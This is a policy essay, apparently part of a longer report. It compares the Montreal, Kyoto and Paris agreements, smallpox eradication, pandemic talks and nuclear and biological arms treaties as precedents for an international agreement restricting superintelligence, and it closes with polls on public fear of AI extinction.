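Other goods depend on mutual restraint, as when countries refrain from testing nuclear weapons. One violator can undermine that restraint, much as one country with smallpox could prevent eradication. But a country that tests a bomb tends to do so because it wants the weapon, whereas failure to vaccinate usually results from a lack of money or clinics, which richer countries can supply.

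A halt to superintelligence fits mutual restraint best if one project anywhere could kill everyone. But AI Impacts classes the technical problem of controlling superintelligence as best effort, because one laboratory could solve it and publish the answer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) finds three types within AI safety. Common testing standards need total effort, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Monitoring is only as good as it is in the worst-monitored country. A breakthrough in proving that systems are safe would need only one best effort.

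Restraint itself is arguably also a matter of total effort, in which each country's contribution does some good whatever the others do. If ten projects each carry an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 18.3 per cent, and stopping one project lowers it to about 16.6 per cent. But if one reckless project carries nearly all the risk, restraint by the other nine achieves almost nothing.

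These classifications call for different policies. A best-effort good mainly needs research money, a weakest-member good needs help for countries that lag, and mutual restraint needs a way to deal with countries that would rather not restrain themselves. Blomquist and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on the best-effort view, because research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. A state might therefore keep a discovery from its rivals even though sharing it would make everyone safer. They also worry that calling AI safety a global responsibility could let the few leading companies and states avoid being held responsible for it.

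### Ozone: a treaty that paid for itself

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

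Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes the difference between the ozone and climate treaties partly to American self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, were about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and about $1.4 trillion if none did. Sunstein notes that acting alone was therefore worthwhile for the United States and some other nations. *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that he credits President Ronald Reagan with seeing that the cancers avoided would justify the expense.

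Economists call countries in this position a privileged group because they have the means and the incentive to provide a public good whatever anyone else does. They therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might sometimes play this role in AI, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests, but that uncoordinated moves by one power could also contribute to a race.

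Fear affected consumers as well as governments. After heavy news coverage, Americans bought far fewer aerosol sprays containing CFCs. This made the products less profitable, weakened the industry's opposition to regulation and encouraged companies to look for substitutes.

Poorer countries had less reason to join. They had produced little of the damage, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. The members of the protocol changed the calculation in three ways:

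- **A delayed schedule.** Developing countries with low consumption could generally wait ten years longer than rich ones before making the same cuts.
- **A fund.** From 1990, richer members paid the agreed extra cost of switching to substitutes. This was a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit given to a member to make joining worth its while.
- **Trade restrictions.** Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries that stayed outside.

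The trade restrictions hurt non-members more as more countries joined. Suppose, for illustration, that joining costs a country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that staying out costs it 0.2 in lost trade for each member. With 30 members, it would lose 6 by staying out, so it stays out. With 60, it would lose 12, so it joins, which makes staying out slightly more costly for the remaining non-members. The restrictions in effect turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Fear of catastrophe does the same in some models of an AI race. Members also had a selfish reason to apply the restrictions, which protected local manufacturers from competitors still using cheap CFCs.

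Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, agrees that these restrictions discouraged free riding and reassured each country that others would join. But he thinks the explanation is incomplete because CFCs also had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. Without those substitutes, the fund would have had to be much larger, and governments might have hesitated to punish outsiders.

Fear of ozone loss probably explains why the United States and other rich countries acted early, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Stronger evidence then helped persuade governments to go from a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals to a full phase-out. But fear doesn't seem to have been enough for the largest developing countries. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after its members had agreed to create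 a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. With only one such treaty, nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed, but a reasonable reading is that countries created the treaty because of fear and low costs, and that its design then led every other country to join.

Compliance was imperfect even with universal membership. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production. Scientists had detected the cheating in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away, but an illegal AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

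### Climate: more talk of catastrophe, little enforcement

In their *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan recount Sunstein's observation that the United States supported ozone controls early but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone and keen on climate. A general willingness to heed scientific warnings can't explain this pattern. Sunstein attributes it to differences in each country's costs and benefits between the two problems. According to the summary of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects in a response that the comparison plays down important differences between ozone and climate, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

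In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The limits applied to 38 countries, as Anomaly recounts, so more than 150 others could benefit without limiting their own emissions, and the 38 had little assurance that their efforts would solve the problem. Cleaner energy was also much more expensive than CFC substitutes, and energy companies in the United States and Australia had a lot to lose and lobbied against the treaty.

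The Kyoto Protocol failed mostly for lack of participation. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise far above its target, and withdrew in 2011. The countries that remained bound by their targets until the end of 2012 all met them, although some did so by buying credits from others, and much of the reduction in emissions came from the earlier collapse of Soviet-era industry.

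Barrett blames Kyoto's lack of an enforcement mechanism. Formally, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But it could avoid this penalty by leaving, as Canada did, or by refusing a target for the next period, as Japan and Russia did. By contrast, a country that left the Montreal Protocol would have exposed itself to the trade restrictions.

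The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by requiring less of them. Each country writes its own pledge and is legally required to report on it, but not to achieve it. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, and faced no penalty under the agreement for either exit. In January 2026, President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention under which the agreement was adopted.

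Countries that stayed in the Paris Agreement have missed deadlines and set targets too weak to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2 degrees Celsius. The great majority missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new pledges. Later that year, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees this century even if every country kept its pledges, and by 2.8 degrees under existing policies.

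Talk of catastrophe changed governments' stated goals. The Kyoto Protocol gave no figure for dangerous warming, whereas the later Copenhagen and Cancún agreements named a limit of 2 degrees. A known threshold can help countries coordinate, as it helped students in laboratory experiments, but diplomats chose the 2-degree limit, and nobody knows where the real thresholds are. Barrett concludes that fear of crossing an uncertain threshold gives countries more reason to cooperate but does not make them more likely to do so.

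Fear of climate change has had some effect. The outlook has improved since 2015, when existing policies were projected to lead to warming of between 3 and 3.5 degrees. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries probably explain much of the improvement, and they became cheap partly because worried governments subsidised them for years. Fear seems to have done more to make emissions cuts cheaper than to persuade countries to accept expensive ones.

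### Smallpox: a gain that every payer could see

In 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it. The last natural infection occurred ten years later. By the usual estimates, the campaign cost about $300 million. Countries that still had the disease paid roughly two thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest. Eradication now saves more than $1 billion a year.

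Rich countries with no smallpox gained directly from eradication. While the virus survived anywhere, they kept vaccinating their own people and checking travellers. Once it was gone, they could stop. The United States recovered its contribution many times over.

Money spent on eradicating smallpox also brought a greater return toward the end. When many countries had the disease, clearing it from one did little for the others, which still had to vaccinate. Clearing it from the last country let all of them stop vaccinating. Donors could see exactly what remained to be done, because the goal was zero cases.

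The smallpox eradication campaign had no dedicated treaty with penalties. Governments acted through resolutions of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, and compliance was easier because no country benefited from letting its people catch smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the campaign despite their Cold War rivalry because one side's success did not harm the other. The Soviet Union donated huge quantities of vaccine.

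### Pandemics: agreed on the danger, divided over the terms

The danger of another pandemic is just as real to governments, which recently lived through one. COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted what WHO describes as the first legally binding pandemic agreement. To reach it, countries left the hardest question to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which would cover how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

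KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have immediate and easy access to data on new pathogens. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. But many lower-income countries remember that rich countries bought those vaccines several times over while poorer ones waited, so they want a guarantee that a country which shares a sample will get the products developed from it.

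Some countries propose a closed database whose users would have to sign a contract with WHO. The contract might require companies to supply a share of their products at a reduced price. WHO already runs a somewhat similar exchange for influenza. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they don't want to make access to data conditional on a contract. They argue that requiring one would slow research when speed matters most.

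James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise in which a company could use the data freely but would have to sign a contract accepting the conditions before selling a product, such as a vaccine, in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the non-profit Third World Network, replies that lower-income countries would by then have lost their bargaining power, because WHO would be trying to get a company to sign when it could refuse.

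Her objection is about timing more than generosity. A country can't take back a genome once it has published it. The vaccines it receives in return arrive months later, when other countries want them too. An AI agreement that asked countries that are behind to stop now in return for a share of the benefits later would require similar trust.

Progress in 2026 was slow:

- **July:** a seventh round of talks ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026).
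- **September:** the eighth round produced no consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found some convergence between delegations, and a few told him that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.
- **November:** negotiators reported "significant progress" after two weeks of talks, on both benefit sharing and access, but still had no finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they planned further sessions for January, February and March.

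Negotiators hope to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the agreement will still bind nobody two years after it was adopted. The United States has left WHO and takes no part in the talks. It has been signing its own deals with individual countries, and some of these deals exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva quoted by KBIA, fears that such deals could undermine the shared system before it is in place.

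Nobody in these negotiations seems to deny that another pandemic will come. The delegates who saw no reason to rush treated the high stakes as a reason to negotiate the terms carefully. Governments can accept that a danger makes a treaty necessary and still be unable to agree on who should give what, and when.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

| | Danger | Certainty about it | Who paid | What the agreement added to fear | Result by late 2026 |
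|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal, 1987) | Millions of skin cancers | Fairly high, then very high | Rich countries, which also helped poorer ones | Trade restrictions, a fund and a delayed schedule | Universal membership, CFCs almost gone |
| Climate (Kyoto, 1997) | Large, possibly catastrophic | High on warming, low on thresholds | 38 richer countries | Binding targets with a weak penalty | US never joined, Canada left |
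| Climate (Paris, 2015) | Large, possibly catastrophic | Very high on warming, low on thresholds | Each country as it chose | Public pledges and reporting | Nearly all joined, US left twice, pledges too weak |
| Smallpox (from 1967) | About two million deaths a year | Complete | Affected countries, with foreign help | Vaccine, money and staff | Eradicated |
| Pandemics (2025) | COVID-19 killed at least 20 million | High that one will come, low on when | Not settled | A proposed exchange of data for vaccines | Not in force |

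In these few cases, the size of the danger is a poor predictor of compliance. Ozone depletion probably threatened fewer lives than climate change or another pandemic, but acting on it was cheap and the benefits to those paying most were obvious. An AI pause would be expensive, and although narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits companies and armies hope to get from superintelligence, no substitute would provide them all.

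None of these dangers was likely to kill everyone, however. Governments that wouldn't give up much to avoid 2 degrees of warming might give up a great deal to avoid extinction, if they believed the risk was real. Climate agreements also involve nearly 200 countries and a huge number of polluters. By contrast, the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a deal between them could cover most of the problem at first.

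Governments could also learn from partial failure, which an AI agreement might not allow. The members of the Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut and deepened it as the evidence improved. Illegal CFC-11 did some damage before anyone noticed, but the ozone layer could still recover. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a single undetected violation could cause human extinction.

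These agreements differ most from an AI treaty in that none required a great power to give up a possible decisive advantage over its rivals. Countries that kept making CFCs or burning coal got cheaper refrigerators or electricity, which they could not use to disarm their enemies. The United States could phase out CFCs without fearing that a country that cheated would soon be able to defeat it. No American president could be sure of the same under a treaty restricting superintelligence.

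## Did fear of nuclear and biological weapons make states keep arms treaties?

Arms treaties are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than treaties on the ozone layer or disease, because they restrict military power and the leaders who negotiated them sometimes spoke of the end of civilisation. Some of these treaties held for decades, but states broke or abandoned others even though the weapons were no less deadly.

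### 1946: an offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. He told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction, but warned that "terror is not enough" to keep people from using the bomb, since terror had never stopped them from using other weapons.

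*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes most of the design to a group of American experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed inspection alone would fail, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto and which might include atomic attack.

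The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan of his own.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment | Swift and international | Left to each country's own laws |
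| Security Council veto | None on atomic matters | Stays |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm while nobody could check what Soviet scientists were building. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to block the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

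Zaidi and Dafoe say the failure had more than enough causes. The American military wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, would not have accepted inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States, because they would have shown it where to bomb. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either.

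The failure of international control is weaker evidence than it seems that fear can't overcome rivalry, because the people who decided were not very afraid, though scientists and much of the American public were. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe list policymakers worrying far more about an arms race as one of the few changes that might have saved international control.

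Public alarm did help turn a plan that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy in 1946. But much of the support was shallow, and Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. Fear also led some people to favor the opposite policy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets got the bomb.

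### Why most states never built one

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, usually gets much of the credit. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promise never to acquire them. In exchange, the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all members may share civil nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that material from civil reactors does not go into bombs.

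Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have reason to comply as long as their neighbours do, because a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours have none either. Inspections give each country some assurance that the others are complying. Alliances probably mattered more than this mutual restraint. West Germany and Japan could both have built bombs, but the United States had promised to defend them. It could also threaten to withdraw its protection, and under American pressure South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and dropped a secret weapons programme. Access to civil nuclear technology was a more doubtful reward for joining, since reactors and trained engineers bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

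The states that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or left it had particular enemies and no ally they fully trusted. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and saw it test a bomb two years later. Pakistan feared India, and Israel had hostile neighbours on nearly every side. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, feared the United States. All four governments knew what a nuclear war would do, and they saw that as a reason to have the bomb because they thought it would stop an enemy from attacking.

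South Africa, by contrast, is the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, as its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, points out in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). He says humanitarian principles have guided its disarmament policy since the end of apartheid. The apartheid government that dismantled the six bombs around 1990 had other reasons too. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white leadership may not have wanted to hand the weapons to its successors.

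The treaty's excellent record is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it seems. Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons they could not easily have built, and the five that already had them were allowed to keep them.

### Did nuclear winter change leaders' minds?

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block so much sunlight that harvests would fail across the northern hemisphere. They called this nuclear winter. They thought 100 megatons exploded over cities, less than 1 per cent of the power of the world's strategic arsenals, might be enough to cause it. If they were right, a state that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack could starve even if the enemy never fired back. This would make nuclear war more like the feared AI catastrophe, in which the winner of the race to build AI dies with everyone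 else.

There is some evidence that the idea reached the leaders of both superpowers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said in 2000 that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. President Ronald Reagan told an interviewer in 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He told Congress in 1984 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and he and Gorbachev repeated this in a joint statement in Geneva in 1985 (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

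The timing fits less well on closer inspection. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles covered by that treaty in November 1981, well before Sagan and his colleagues published. Huge protests in western Europe did not stop the United States from deploying new missiles there in late 1983, and the Soviet Union responded by walking out of the talks. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for what it was already doing, including research on missile defence. By 1986 other climate scientists were predicting milder cooling. Gorbachev also needed to rescue a failing economy, and in April 1986 the Chernobyl nuclear accident showed him what radiation could do.

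The treaty's content is probably the best evidence against a large effect. It covered only about 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons. The scientists estimated that the remaining 96 per cent could cause a nuclear winter many times over, so a leader following the science would have demanded far deeper cuts. Fear seems to have strengthened two leaders who already wanted an agreement and given them popular support, but examples of people in power whose policy it reversed are harder to find.

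### 2,692 missiles destroyed

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Stalin had refused to let foreign inspectors in forty years before the treaty, but under it inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and continuously monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

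The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, so rivals can agree to an uneven bargain. In return, the United States gave up missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory in about ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty could not reach most of the United States. Inspection made cheating hard to hide, and neither country had much to gain from it because both still had thousands of long-range weapons that could destroy the same targets.

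The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. A nuclear war would have been about as terrible in 2019 as in 1987, but Russia and the United States had come to want the missiles more.

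### The end of New START

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s as a hopeful precedent because bitter rivals cooperated on a matter of existential importance. It acknowledges that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals. They did begin a long series of limits, the last of which was New START. That treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

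New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* has since described the United States and Russia as having no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations on limiting their arsenals. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict itself while China was expanding its arsenal.

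China's arsenal is growing toward a projected 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to the Pentagon estimate that Ozimek cites. China refuses to join the United States and Russia in three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Countries ahead and behind in AI would have the same dispute over what each side's fair share of an agreement is.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and repeated a 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

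Some older agreements have outlasted the limits. Kommersant notes that a 1971 accord on preventing accidental nuclear war is still in force. It helps each side avoid misreading the other but doesn't require either to give up warheads. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 also requires little of either country, so it could well last, but its survival would be poor evidence that they would accept a pause.

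### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits members from developing, making or storing biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it, and at about the same time greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, a disease the Soviet Union had helped to eradicate.

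The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

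Plague and smallpox can spread back to the country that releases them, so these weapons threaten their owner much more directly than a stored missile does. That risk did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty that banned them. Its planners may have expected to vaccinate their own people in time, and none of them thought the programme could kill everyone on earth. They also seem to have believed that the United States was cheating. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones, but without inspections he could not prove that it had ended.

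Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have complied, probably because they never wanted biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss violations while exposing military and commercial secrets. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Similarly, a forbidden AI training run may look like a permitted one from outside the building.

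### The treaty that rests on horror

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, bans the weapons completely, and its supporters base their case on the harm the weapons do to people. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the treaty puts humanitarian consequences at the centre of disarmament, according to Africanews. By late 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, as UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports, while more than 12,000 nuclear warheads remained.

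None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and all nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. No NATO member has joined either, because the alliance relies on American, British and French nuclear weapons. Nearly all the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban required little more of them, and much less than it would have required of the nuclear-armed states and NATO members.

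Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had already influenced nuclear-armed states. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for the victims of its own, but neither country gave up any warheads.

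The nuclear-armed states do not dispute that their weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they think having them makes nuclear war less likely. Tan's model of an AI race shows how similar reasoning could lead a government that fears extinction to build superintelligence first.

### A known enemy and a dangerous machine

Deterrence works through the threat of punishment. A government considering a nuclear attack knows who would strike back and roughly with what. This may well be why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck probably helped. But governments have shown far less restraint in building or keeping nuclear weapons than in using them. An agreement on superintelligence would have to stop states from building it, so eight decades without nuclear war are a weak precedent.

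Deterrence also makes small violations tolerable. If one party to New START had secretly deployed 100 extra warheads, it would have exceeded the limit by about 6 per cent, and the other party could still have destroyed it in return. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate, and that nobody can see a similar plateau for AI. A state that agreed to stop at a given level of AI capability would have to worry much more about a rival that went slightly further.

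In principle, a danger that comes from the technology itself should give states a stronger reason for restraint. A bomb in storage does not threaten to kill its owner's whole population, whereas superintelligence might, even without an enemy. A government convinced of this would not want the system even if no other state could have it. But in 1945 everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched.

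Leaders can also explain away the danger from AI more easily than the danger of nuclear war. A leader who orders the building of superintelligence can hope that the country's own engineers will make it safe, but one who orders a nuclear attack has to expect that the enemy will do its best to retaliate.

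## Do warnings of extinction win public support for costly agreements?

A leader who isn't afraid of superintelligence may still have to answer to voters who are. A warning of extinction can move a government this way only if voters believe it, care about it more than most other problems, support an agreement, and keep supporting it once they know the cost. Leaders must also fear the consequences of ignoring them. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people in Western countries believe the warning and support restraint in principle, but few American voters rank AI among their most important issues.

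### How many people believe it?

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI when The Argument, an American magazine, polled them between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Concern probably didn't halve in those eight months, since the polls covered different groups and "destroy humanity" could include a collapse that leaves survivors.

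The British company Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at how AI companies were behaving. In the United States, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports a similar total for France, 62 per cent, with only 6 per cent seeing no danger. These answers can't be turned into probabilities, because people might disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of extinction is moderate or enormous.

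In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an even higher share of Americans, 73 per cent, were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents. Limits on misuse might satisfy many of that 52 per cent without a halt to superintelligence development.

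No agreement could work without China, but comparable polls from there are scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country's population, and a person can expect benefits from today's AI while fearing superintelligence. The Chinese public may well be less alarmed about AI than the American public, but the survey is weak evidence of Chinese views on extinction risk.

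### Why don't more people put it first?

In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and about 2 per cent did both. Roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with about one in 18 other voters. These ratios are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to people's priorities.

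A larger share of respondents chose AI in a survey with a longer list of concerns. GZERO Media (2026) reports a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Both surveys predate the public alarm of September 2026.

One person who gives up chatbots doesn't measurably lower the risk of extinction, just as one Magdeburg student couldn't save a group in which nobody else bought chips. People who read a warning of extinction and open a chatbot within the hour are therefore less inconsistent than they seem, although SmarterArticles calls this behavior strange.

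People may also not think of extinction as a special kind of disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst. But in the basic version, fewer than a quarter of participants thought that going from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80 per cent dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the step to extinction is much worse, because it prevents all future generations. More than three quarters judged that step to be worse when told that survivors would go on to build an extremely good future.

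This matters less for an AI agreement than it might seem. Voters can want to avoid their own deaths without caring about distant generations, and they could support a treaty to prevent a disaster that kills most people as strongly as one to prevent extinction.

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in three experiments. People who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did. This result may not carry over to legislatures, which have to choose which bills to debate even if their members are very concerned about both.

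### When fear leads to action

Most research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, is about personal risks such as smoking. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples and found that these messages change attitudes and behaviour somewhat. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. The messages worked better when they told people how to protect themselves, and when they called for a single action rather than a lasting habit. Kim Witte's influential theory explains why advice helps. According to the theory, people try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something effective about it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, often through denial or avoidance.

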